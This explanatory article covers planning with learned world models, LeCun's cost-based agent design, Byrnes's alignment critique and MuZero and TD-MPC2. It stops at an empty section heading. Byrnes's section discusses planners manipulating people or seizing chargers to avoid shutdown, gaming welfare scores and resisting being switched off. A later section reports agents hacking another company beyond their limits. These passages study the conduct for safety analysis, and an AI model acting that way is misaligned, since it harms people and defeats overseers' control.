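# Planning with learned world models, and whether safety rules can be costs

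## How an agent plans with a learned world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. To plan with one, an agent generates candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and acts on the sequence with the best score. Researchers have built such agents for robot arms, road vehicles and web browsing. The idea dates to the 1960s and 1970s, as Bertsekas recounts in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and it became known as model predictive control (MPC) through its early uses in chemical process control. MPC engineers often write their models by hand, from physics. In the newer systems, a neural network learns the model from recorded data, often camera images. This extends the method to settings for which nobody has equations, but the predictions are less dependable.

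The alternative to a planner is a reactive policy, a network that maps the current observation straight to an action, or to a short run of actions, without searching when it acts. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Reinforcement learning stores the policy as an explicit function of the state and improves it through trial and error, whereas model predictive control (MPC) solves a new optimisation problem at every time step. A reactive policy is faster than a planner because it needs only one pass through the network to produce an action. But a planner's designer can set the task after training by changing the cost (the number the planner tries to minimise), without changing the world model. Much of the safety interest in planners comes from this, because a designer could in principle write a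 rule such as "do not hit the wall" into the cost without retraining anything.

### One planning cycle

In a simulated task called Push-T, a circular pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner receives an image of how the scene should look at the end. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to study why planners fail. One cycle of MPC on such a task runs as follows.

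1. A network encodes the current camera image as a latent state $z_0$, the list of numbers into which it compresses an observation. It encodes the goal image in the same way.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of $H$ actions. $H$ is the horizon; Jia and colleagues use six planning steps, each of which covers five steps of the simulator.
3. The world model $F$ predicts $z_1 = F(z_0, a_0)$, then $z_2 = F(z_1, a_1)$, and so on to $z_H$. The resulting predicted trajectory is a rollout. Only $z_0$ comes from a real image, and every later state comes from an earlier prediction.
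4. The planner computes a score for each rollout.
5. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence, or the first few, and drops the rest.
6. The agent takes a new observation and begins again at step 1.

The last two steps make the procedure MPC. Predictions far along a rollout are the least reliable, and a new observation clears the accumulated error. A planner can reuse the dropped actions by shifting the old plan forward one step and starting the next search from there. Some systems skip the replanning. For example, the standard Push-T planner that Jia and colleagues examine executes all six steps without taking a new observation.

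### The score

The score of a sequence is the sum of the predicted step costs plus an estimate of whatever cost remains at the end of the rollout:

$$J(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(z_t, a_t) + V(z_H)$$

Here $c$ is the predicted cost of one step, and $V$ is the critic, a learned estimate of the total cost after a given state. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) uses the same formula with rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, and multiplies later terms by a discount factor so that they count for less.

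Without the critic, a planner with a short horizon ignores everything after step $H$. Hansen and colleagues call such a solution myopic. In their example of a simulated humanoid learning to run, short rollouts can settle how the joints move, while the critic guides the direction of travel. A designer could lengthen the horizon instead, but longer rollouts take more computation and accumulate more prediction error. A better critic allows a shorter horizon, and *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as a reason to learn the critic from data. In a small maze test of *TACTIC* (2026), a system that controls a robot's whole arm by touch and vision, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a critic at the end of the rollout and in 2 of 10 without it. This suggests that the critic helps, but ten trials are too few to establish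 by how much.

Many planners that work from a goal image have no critic. They score a plan by the distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal image, which they use as an estimate of the remaining cost. This estimate is poor when the agent must first move away from the goal, for example when a robot arm has to fetch an object before placing it.

The planner scores each action by adding its immediate cost to the critic's estimate of the remaining cost. For example, at a fork in a path, going left costs 1 now and the critic's estimate is 9, while going right costs 3 now and the estimate is 4. A controller that considers only the immediate cost would go left, but the planner goes right because the total is 7 rather than 10. With a horizon of one step, the planner depends on the critic for all costs beyond that step, so errors in the critic's estimates can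 change the decision. If the estimate for the left were 5, the planner would go left too. An error that added the same amount to both estimates would not change the choice.

A reactive policy can also learn to go right at the fork. After enough trips, with total costs near 10 on the left and 7 on the right, its network outputs "right" there without any rollout. The example therefore illustrates what a planner computes, but not whether planning improves the agent's performance. That has to be measured, ideally by running the same agent with and without search.

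The evidence on whether searching ahead helps is mixed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, contains a trained network that can pick a move instantly, but the program still searches many moves ahead before it plays. Bertsekas reports a common belief that this long lookahead is the main source of its strength. AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, however, and searching with a learned model can make results worse. Jia and colleagues tried several ways of using recorded demonstrations on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each new task, they retrieved stretches of demonstration that began and ended in arm positions similar to those in the task. When the robot executed the average of the nearest stretches, with no world model, it solved 127 of 168 tasks. When the world model chose among the stretches, the robot solved at most 87. On Push-T, however,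 a search with the world model that started from the demonstrations did better than the plain average.

An agent can also combine the two approaches. Hansen and colleagues train a reactive policy alongside the planner and add its suggestions to the planner's candidates, where only good suggestions influence the final plan.

### Two ways of searching

The first way is to sample action sequences and refine them, usually with the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM starts from a bell-shaped distribution over action sequences, draws a batch from it, and scores each sequence with the world model. It keeps the few with the lowest cost, called elites, and refits the mean and spread of the distribution to them. It repeats these steps over several rounds, so the distribution narrows around low-cost sequences, and the final mean becomes the plan. Jia and colleagues' planner draws 300 sequences in each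 of 30 rounds and keeps 10 elites, so each plan takes 9,000 evaluations, each a six-step rollout. A reactive policy needs only one pass through its network. CEM treats the world model as a black box, using only its scores. It isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and, according to the appendix to *LeWorldModel* (2026), it becomes harder to apply as the action space grows.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a variant of CEM with softer weights. CEM keeps the elites and drops the rest, while MPPI averages all the sequences, weighting each in proportion to $e^{-J/\lambda}$. A lower temperature $\lambda$ makes the weights favour low-cost sequences more sharply. In the fork example with $\lambda = 1$, the plan with cost 7 gets about twenty times the weight of the plan with cost 10; with $\lambda = 3$, it gets less than three times. Hansen and colleagues combine the two methods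 by applying the soft weights only to the best sequences. Softer weights do not always help. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compared planners with 9,000 evaluations each, and MPPI did worse than CEM on most tasks when both searched over raw actions.

The second way is gradient descent. A world model is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how the score would change if each action in the sequence changed slightly. The planner starts from a random sequence, shifts all its actions a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats:

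$$a \leftarrow a - \eta \, \nabla_a J(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This takes far fewer rollouts than sampling. It also has a characteristic weakness, which Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, traced by running the optimised plans in the simulator. The search drifted towards sequences that reached the goal according to the model and failed in the environment. On the same simulated maze, CEM showed almost no such gap.

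*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures this drift in a simulated four-legged robot steered through a maze. Its world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of network that learns to predict latent states rather than pixels. At 720 points in the maze, the researchers compared the predicted distance from the current target with the true distance after the simulator ran the same actions. The true distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The model was still of some use for ranking plans. Its scores correlated with real outcomes at 0.41 for recorded action sequences, but at −0.03 for sequences produced by long gradient searches. A world model can therefore be good enough to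 choose among sensible plans but still be a bad guide for constructing new ones.

Agrawal and colleagues reduced the problem by training their model further on deliberately perturbed states and actions. Gradient planning then matched or beat CEM across their tasks in a tenth of the time.

Planning by sampling can fail too. Jia and colleagues separate search failures, in which the planner never tries a good plan that would have scored well, from scoring failures, in which a bad plan gets the better score. In 17 of CEM's 20 failures on a development set of Push-T tasks, a known solution had a lower cost than all 900 recorded candidates, which points to a search failure. On Metaworld, the problem was the predictions. The cost separated successes from failures well when Jia and colleagues computed it from the real outcome (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly at all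 when they computed it from the predicted outcome (0.54). More search is therefore a sensible response on Push-T, but on Metaworld it mostly finds plans whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones.

### Why long horizons call for hierarchy

Longer plans are harder for two reasons. Errors compound over a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its mistakes. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon. With four possible actions per step, there are about a million sequences of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. Real robots' actions vary continuously, so this count is only an illustration, but in either case 9,000 samples cover less of the space as the plan gets longer. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives both difficulties as reasons for planning at more than one level.

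A hierarchical planner has a coarse level that sets subgoals and a fine level that finds actions to reach the next one. The coarse level plans in macro-actions, which are learned summaries of runs of primitive actions. If each macro-action covers five steps, a plan of twenty steps takes four coarse decisions, and four options at each decision make 256 possible sequences. Macro-actions also shorten rollouts. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test on robot recordings in which the fine model needed up to 16 successive predictions to predict two seconds ahead, while the coarse model needed one. The fine model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

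### Where a safety rule can enter

A designer can add the rule "do not hit the wall" to a planner in three ways. A penalty term adds a finite amount to the cost of any plan whose rollout hits the wall, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. A hard constraint rules out every plan whose rollout hits the wall, whatever its task score. A safety filter checks the action or plan the planner has picked and replaces it, for example with a stop, if it predicts that the robot would hit the wall.

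If the right-hand branch of the fork scraped a wall, a penalty of 2 would raise its total from 7 to 9, and the planner would still take it. With a penalty of 4, the planner would go left. A hard constraint would make it go left whatever the totals were, and a filter would let it pick the right-hand branch and then block the move. Setting the weight of the penalty is a separate problem, which the planning agents SafeDreamer and SPOWL approach by treating safety as a second cost with a limit. The choice of weight matters a great deal for LeCun's proposal for an agent governed by built-in costs.

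With hard constraints, an agent may at some point have no plan that satisfies them. Bertsekas describes two ways to handle this. Engineers can work out in advance which states allow the system to always stay within bounds, which takes substantial calculation. More simply, they can replace the constraint with a penalty in the score.

All three devices also depend on predictions. As Reiter and colleagues note, MPC can guarantee that a plan meets its constraints, but only relative to a particular model of the environment. If that model is a learned network, a rollout that clears a wall is weak evidence that the robot will clear it. Search makes the problem worse because a planner that looks for the lowest-cost rollout tends to find plans whose costs the model underestimates, as Liu and colleagues' measurements illustrate. These can include plans where the model misses a collision. A safety filter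 avoids this problem only to the extent that it relies on something other than the planner's own world model.

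## LeCun's proposal for an agent governed by built-in costs

Yann LeCun has proposed an agent whose cost expresses everything its designers want from it, including safety rules. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the agent's parts, how they would learn and how the agent would use them to plan. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He calls the document a position paper, credits earlier researchers with almost all of its ideas, and expects that building the agent will probably take many years. The paper argues for the design but reports no experiments.

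### The six modules

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings and represents it as a latent state. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions. LeCun wants it to be a JEPA, because a network that predicts latent states can leave out unpredictable details, such as the ripples on a pond. The actor proposes action sequences and searches for the one with the lowest cost. The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for example by directing perception to the relevant objects. It adapts a single world model to each task, so knowledge from one task is available for the next.

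The sixth module computes the cost. LeCun calls its output "energy" and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort. It has two parts:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), \qquad IC(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

The intrinsic cost $IC$, which the designers fix in advance, measures how bad the state $s$ is right now. For a robot, its terms might penalise excessive force on the body, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests a term for curiosity and social terms that would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. The trainable critic $TC$ learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, but LeCun argues that neither learning nor outside modification may alter the intrinsic terms themselves, because the agent's behaviour could then drift.

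The critic learns from the agent's own records. The memory stores each state $s_\tau$ with its time and its intrinsic cost. Later, the critic retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost that arose some time $\delta$ afterwards, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error:

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

Suppose a robot reaches over a hot stove, and two seconds later its heat sensor produces an intrinsic cost of 5. The critic learns to predict a cost near 5 from the reaching state. Next time, the planner can avoid the stove even if its rollout ends before the burn. The memory used to train the critic also holds states that the world model only imagined, so the world model's mistakes can affect what the critic learns.

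### Mode 1 and Mode 2

LeCun's agent can act in two modes, which he compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast thinking) and System 2 (slow thinking). In Mode 1, a reactive policy network $A$ computes the action from the current state, $a[0] = A(s[0])$. The agent also computes the cost of that state, but only to store it for training.

Mode 2 is model predictive control, as LeCun acknowledges. The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest total predicted cost:

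$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

Planners of this kind usually add the critic's estimate only once, at the end of the rollout, but LeCun's $C$ includes it at every step. Taken literally, the sum can count the same danger twice, once when the critic predicts it and again when it occurs, so a working version would need a more careful formula.

LeCun favours gradient search, so he wants every module to be differentiable, which lets a computer calculate gradients through all of them. Where the cost jumps between one action and the next, he would use other methods, such as tree search. A rule like "do not hit the wall" creates such a jump unless the designer smooths it, for instance by adding a cost for coming close to the wall.

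Planning is slow and uses the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan for just one task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes that the agent train a policy network to imitate its plans. The agent first solves a task in Mode 2, which gives a sequence of optimised actions $\check{a}[t]$, and then trains the network to bring $A(s[t])$ close to $\check{a}[t]$. After enough training, it can do the task in Mode 1 with a single pass through the network, while other policies handle other tasks. The trained policy can also provide a starting point for a later search, which makes planning faster.

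The difference between the modes matters for safety because a rule in the cost directly affects actions only in Mode 2. In Mode 1, the agent acts from habits that approximate plans the rule shaped. If a child steps in front of a robot that is acting from habit, nothing in Mode 1 predicts the collision or calculates its cost. The agent would need some way to recognise that it should stop and plan.

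### The multi-level planner

LeCun also sketches a planner with several levels, using a stack of JEPAs that he calls H-JEPA. The lower network predicts detailed states a short way ahead, and the upper network compresses those states further so that it can predict over a longer period. In his example, a driver can predict the car's exact path over the next few seconds, but only the rough route and arrival time for the whole trip.

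The upper level searches for abstract actions that lead to a low cost at the end of the plan. Each abstract action is a condition that the detailed state should meet at a given time. On a commute, one condition might be that the traveller has reached the train station. A cost module measures how far a predicted state is from meeting the condition, and the lower level searches for real actions that reduce this cost. LeCun describes this process as top-down, but suggests that optimising both levels together would work better. He doesn't explain how the configurator, which he calls the most mysterious part of the design, would learn to break a task into subgoals. Zhang, Terver and colleagues presented a working multi-level planner, also called H-JEPA, in 2026.

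Planning at several levels makes it harder to place a safety rule. In the driving example, the upper level ignores other cars and traffic signals, so it cannot assign a cost to hitting another car. The lower level could, but only within its short horizon and after the upper level has chosen the route.

Uncertainty also makes planning harder, because the same action can have several outcomes. With $k$ possible outcomes at each of $t$ steps, there are $k^t$ possible futures, usually too many to check. LeCun proposes to sample them and choose the plan with the lowest average cost, or to combine the average with the variance so that the agent takes fewer risks. A plan can have a low average cost and still risk a disaster, since an accident with a cost of 100 and a one per cent chance of happening adds only 1 to the average.

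### What LeCun specifies about guardrails

LeCun thinks it may be appropriate for the configurator to adjust only the weights of the intrinsic cost terms. More complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He is willing to let the configurator change the critic more freely.

He also gives examples of states that should have a high intrinsic cost, such as being close to fire or extreme heat, or wielding dangerous tools. Meta AI's account of the proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, includes violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the examples. Because the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, these constraints would be penalty terms rather than hard constraints.

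In a later talk, LeCun presented the design as a way to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and claimed that it would make AI safe and steerable. The argument is that an agent that acts only on plans with a low predicted cost will avoid harm if harm is assigned a high enough cost. The agent is supposed to be safe by construction, meaning that its safety comes from how it chooses actions and not from later training or supervision.

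The claim depends on details that LeCun leaves open. He doesn't list the guardrail terms or give a formula for any of them. A person can easily understand "wielding dangerous tools", but a designer would have to turn it into a number calculated from a state.

It is also unclear what the cost terms would measure. A sensor can register heat that is present now, but during planning the intrinsic cost has to be computed from predicted latent states, in which no single number need correspond to temperature. The world model may even have dropped the relevant detail as too hard to predict. In his discussion of JEPA training, LeCun suggests a partial remedy, adding outputs that learn to predict quantities known to matter for a class of tasks. Designers could train one to predict the distance to the nearest person and base a guardrail on it, though the guardrail would be only as reliable as that prediction.

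Another problem is that LeCun's formula sets no minimum for the weights, so another module could cancel a fixed term by reducing its weight to zero. A smaller reduction could also be unsafe. In the earlier fork example, a penalty of 4 kept the planner away from the wall, but a penalty of 2 did not. If the configurator halved the weight of the larger penalty to help the agent concentrate on its task, the planner would scrape the wall.

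### The case for built-in costs

LeCun compares four ways to determine an agent's behaviour. Designers can program the behaviour directly, write an objective that the agent plans to meet, train a policy to copy an expert, or have the agent infer an objective from an expert's behaviour. He prefers written objectives to programmed behaviour because they are simpler to engineer and more robust when conditions change. For example, if a road is closed, an agent programmed to follow a fixed route fails, but one that plans how to reach its destination can look for another route.

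The same reasoning supports putting safety rules in the cost. The rules are explicit, so people can read the terms, argue about them and test them one at a time. In a policy trained by reward, whatever the network has learned about safety is spread across its parameters. A planner also applies the rules when it acts, comparing the available plans even in situations that never came up in training, so it can reject a dangerous plan without first having an accident. LeCun gives the example of a driver who knows enough physics to slow down before a bend, while a system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts.

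Designers can also change the rules without retraining the world model. In LeCun's design, however, the critic and the Mode 1 habits would need more training, because the critic learned from the old costs and the habits copy old plans. LeCun also forbids outside modification of the intrinsic cost, so designers would have to make such changes before deployment or relax his condition.

Separating the modules could also help with oversight. If the world model only predicts, and people can interpret its latent states, an overseer could examine a plan's predicted outcome and stop the plan before the agent acts. This would be difficult with a network that produces actions directly. But the benefit depends on the modules' functions staying separate. LeCun allows gradients of the cost to flow back through perception and the world model for learning as well as for planning. If designers used those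 gradients to train the world model's predictions, the system could lower its predicted costs by making the predictions overoptimistic, without acting any better.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed critique is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI systems safe motivations. Byrnes accepts much of the architecture and thinks it could lead to controllable AI, but he objects that nobody knows how to specify an intrinsic cost that would achieve this. He reproduces LeCun's main statements about the intrinsic cost but omits the sentence on guardrails, which wouldn't have answered his objection because it doesn't say what the guardrails are.

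Byrnes first argues that some of the proposed costs work against human control. A planner penalised for a low battery will favour plans that secure its electricity supply. If its world model predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, the best-scoring plan could be to manipulate them or take control of the charger. Similar reasoning applies to pain and curiosity. These are examples of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek power and resources and to keep running.

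Byrnes considers two replies. One is that designers could remove hunger, pain and curiosity from the cost, but he thinks that an agent may need curiosity to learn, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. The other is that people could treat the agent well, since humans also feel hunger and pain and can still be good colleagues. Byrnes answers that most humans have separate motives for kindness, which designers would have to build into the agent. LeCun argued in an article he co-wrote for *Scientific American* that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, but Byrnes's argument starts from the drives in the cost and doesn't assume that intelligence creates any. How serious the problem is depends on what the agent can do, and a warehouse robot with a cost for low battery, for example, has few ways to gain power over anyone.

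#### Writing human welfare as a cost

LeCun suggests that the agent could find it rewarding when nearby humans are joyful and unpleasant when they are in pain. To examine the idea, Byrnes had to guess how someone might build it. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby humans are happy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a combined score from the video. The designers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

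Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they praise it continually. The people would seem happy, and the score might be close to perfect. He thinks some failure of this kind is likely, though he doesn't claim that an AI would certainly do this. The score measures visible signs of welfare, which a capable planner may be able to produce without making people better off.

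A commenter replied that LeCun's intrinsic cost would receive latent states, not raw video. This matches LeCun's description of the input as states from perception or from the world model. Byrnes agreed that using latent states might make the network generalise better, but saw two new difficulties. People would have to label states they cannot easily interpret. The latent states would also change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost stays frozen. In a simplified case, the frozen cost depends on one number in the latent state that tracks human distress. After further training, that number might represent something else.

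The commenter proposed training separate networks to translate latent states into text that people can understand, and updating the upper levels of the world model so slowly that they might change little over five years. Slow updates would keep the cost matched to the latent states, but the agent would lose much of its ability to learn. Another suggestion was to start with a network trained on large amounts of video and then fit a small classifier of human feelings to it. Byrnes had no objection to this training method, but he didn't think it was the hard part of the problem.

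#### A critic in unfamiliar situations

Even with a perfect intrinsic cost, the agent would depend on its critic. The critic learns from past experience, and Byrnes argues that a powerful agent will consider plans unlike anything in its past, especially if it can invent new technology. A critic that has learned about hot stoves may assign a low cost to a state in which the robot is about to spill acid, because acid has never appeared in its records.

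One response is to penalise the agent for entering unfamiliar states. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but warns that the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. That may be acceptable for a robot with a narrow job, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the broadly capable agent that LeCun describes. Byrnes also suggests that researchers might learn to read the critic's network directly, to check which outcomes it rates well without relying on a perfect intrinsic cost. A commenter suggested that training might also leave the actor minimising something other than the critic's output.

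#### A planner that finds the cost's errors

Errors in the cost do more damage when a planner searches through many options. Suppose a thousand plans all have a true cost of 10, and the estimates are wrong by up to 5 in either direction. The planner will choose a plan with an estimated cost of about 5, because picking the lowest estimate favours plans whose costs are most underestimated. If some of the plans are harmful and the critic underestimates the harm, the planner is more likely to choose them.

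Byrnes describes this as an adversarial problem in which the agent itself is the adversary. In one of his examples, an AI gets a good score for watching films of happy people, starts to make its own films, and discovers odd visual textures that push the score higher. People who then wanted to turn the films off would be in conflict with the AI. Liu and colleagues' maze measurements are small-scale evidence for the underlying mechanism, that search exploits errors. Their robot had no cost for human welfare, so the experiment doesn't support the specific outcomes that Byrnes fears.

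*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a response to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture. Its author answers this objection by observing that people also talk themselves into plans that exploit flaws in their own judgement, so the problem is unsolved for humans too. The author recommends that agents rely more on scientific theories than on intuitive guesses, and that people and AI systems continually compare their theories and work through their disagreements, but calls these measures responses and not solutions. They might help expose a bad plan, but they don't make a critic's estimate more accurate or limit how hard a planner searches.

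Byrnes anticipates the reply that singling out the intrinsic cost is unfair because every part of LeCun's proposal is a sketch. He answers that researchers should work out the intrinsic cost first, because if they solve everything else before they know how to write it, they will have a recipe for capable agents that are indifferent to people. Byrnes's objection is strongest against the long-term aim of human-level AI. Researchers can test cost terms on limited robots now, and what they learn would help show how hard the problem is.

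### AMI Labs and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build systems of this kind at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), the Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former engineering head at Meta's AI research laboratory, is chief executive. The company plans to work on industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. LeCun describes systems that, as in his 2022 design, will predict what happens next and use those predictions to choose actions.

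LeCun's public case for the company is mostly about capability. At a conference in Paris in July, he argued that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). This argument supports building world models, but it doesn't address whether a cost can keep an agent safe.

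LeCun spoke about safety more directly in an interview with *Fortune* on 1 October. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do. He blamed the sandboxes meant to contain the agents, closed environments that he described as leaky and badly designed. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same remarks and notes that AMI is building world models for industry.

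A sandbox is a barrier around an agent, and its protection doesn't depend on the agent's objective. LeCun's diagnosis therefore gives little reason to favor or reject guardrails in the cost. It also fits poorly with his confidence in explicit objectives. If the agents did what they were asked and still broke into another company, their instructions left out something important. Byrnes expects the same kind of omission in an intrinsic cost.

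The last of the four aims on AMI Labs' website is that its systems should be "controllable and safe". Evidence that guardrails work would have to include the terms in the cost, what they measure, and how often agents still cause harm when the predictions are wrong. Neither this statement nor LeCun's 2022 paper provides that evidence.

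## MuZero, TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer: search completed by a learned critic

LeCun's agent exists only as a design, but several working systems similarly combine a short search with a critic. MuZero plays board games and video games, and TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots. Puppeteer stacks two TD-MPC2 planners to control a simulated humanoid. All three maximise reward, so an overoptimistic critic gives estimates that are too high. None has a penalty term, a hard constraint or a safety filter.

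### Why a few steps can be enough

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, and each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before it (a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99). Its total discounted reward is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. A three-step rollout predicts the first 2.97 of this, and the critic estimates the other 97.03. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and uses this discount factor on many of its tasks, so most of a plan's score can come from the critic. The rollout still affects the critic's share because it determines which state the critic evaluates.

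Without a critic, the planner would need a much longer rollout, and random search soon fails as rollouts get longer. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chain of states. At each state, one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end, and the only reward is at the far end of the chain. If a planner draws 1,000 random sequences of $n$ actions, the chance that at least one of them goes forward every time is

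$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10^n}\right)^{1000}$$

This is 63 per cent for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. The model in this example is already perfect, so improving it wouldn't help. An accurate critic would help, because it gives the forward action the highest value at every state, and an agent could follow those values to the reward without a long search.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the model it searches with. MuZero achieved the best results of its time on Atari games and matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

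MuZero encodes its observations as a latent state. Its world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. Another part of the network then predicts a policy (a probability for each possible action) and a value, which is the critic's estimate. MuZero isn't trained to predict the next image, so the latent state can omit anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies.

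MuZero's search builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the current state and follows the tree, favouring actions that have done well so far, that the policy gives a high probability, or that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches an untried action, the world model predicts the resulting state and the critic estimates its value. MuZero then updates its estimates for every action on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, MuZero picks an action according to how often the simulations chose each one from the current state.

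MuZero also learns from its searches. It trains the policy to match the search's choices, and trains the critic on targets that combine several real rewards with the search's value estimate for a later state. The search therefore affects MuZero's actions, its training data and its training targets.

### How TD-MPC2 learns

A tree search suits games with a limited number of moves, but a robot's joints can move by any amount. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, address such continuous tasks with five learned components:

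- an encoder, $z = h(s)$, which turns an observation $s$ into a latent state;
- latent dynamics, $z' = d(z, a)$, which predict the next latent state;
- a reward head, $\hat r = R(z, a)$, which predicts the reward for one step;
- critics, $\hat q = Q(z, a)$, which estimate the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ and then following the policy;
- a policy prior, $\hat a = p(z)$, which proposes an action that the critics rate highly.

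The first three make up the world model in the narrow sense. The policy prior is a reactive policy that could control the robot by itself, which makes it possible to measure what the planner adds.

TD-MPC2 alternates between acting and learning. The planner controls the robot, and the agent stores the observations, actions and rewards. The agent then trains on short sequences of this data. Training adjusts the encoder and dynamics model so that each predicted latent state is close to the encoding of the real next observation, and adjusts the reward head to match the real rewards. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 doesn't reconstruct images.

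The critics are harder to train because the record doesn't contain the total future reward for each action. TD-MPC2 uses bootstrapping, in which the critic's training target consists of one real reward plus a discounted estimate from the critic itself:

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma \, \bar Q\big(z_{t+1},\, p(z_{t+1})\big)$$

For example, a robot takes an action, earns a reward of 2 and reaches a state that the critic values at 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for that action is 2 + 0.99 × 50 = 51.5. If the critic had valued the action at 48, training would raise that estimate. Over many updates, a reward comes to affect the estimated values of all the actions that led to it. Errors spread back in the same way, so if the true value of the new state were 30, the critic would learn too high a value for the action as well.

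TD-MPC2 has two safeguards against this. $\bar Q$ is a slow-moving average of the critic, so the targets don't jump with every update. The agent also trains five critics, picks two at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target.

The action in the target comes from the policy prior, $p(z_{t+1})$, because running the full planner for every training example would take much more computation. The critics therefore learn how well the policy would do, although the planner chooses the actions in the training data. This mismatch later turned out to be a major source of error.

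### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

The planner uses MPPI, which gives higher-scoring action sequences more weight. In each round it scores 512 sequences of three actions, 24 from the policy prior and 488 sampled from a Gaussian. Each score is the sum of the three predicted rewards and the critics' value estimate at the end of the rollout, with later terms discounted.

The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, weights them by score and refits the distribution to them. It does this for six rounds, or eight if the robot has 20 or more action dimensions. Then it executes the first action and starts the next search from the rest of the plan.

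The policy's proposals give the search some sensible candidates even when almost all random sequences would make the robot fall. The random sequences let the planner find something better than what the policy proposes. For instance, if the policy hasn't yet learned to lengthen the robot's stride, a random sequence with a longer stride may score higher, and later rounds will search around it.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks with the same settings, and it outperformed earlier methods in all four groups of tasks. On a task where a robot arm had to pick up any of 74 household objects, it succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, while the other methods failed to learn. They also trained single agents, each on 80 tasks, and the average score rose from 16.0 out of 100 for a network with 1 million parameters to 70.6 for one with 317 million. A later system, Newt,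 extends the method to hundreds of tasks described in language, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

These results measure only task performance. Hansen and colleagues warn that a badly specified reward can have unintended consequences, and that giving a learned model unrestricted control of a physical robot could be catastrophic without additional safety checks. TD-MPC2 includes no such checks.

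### Puppeteer

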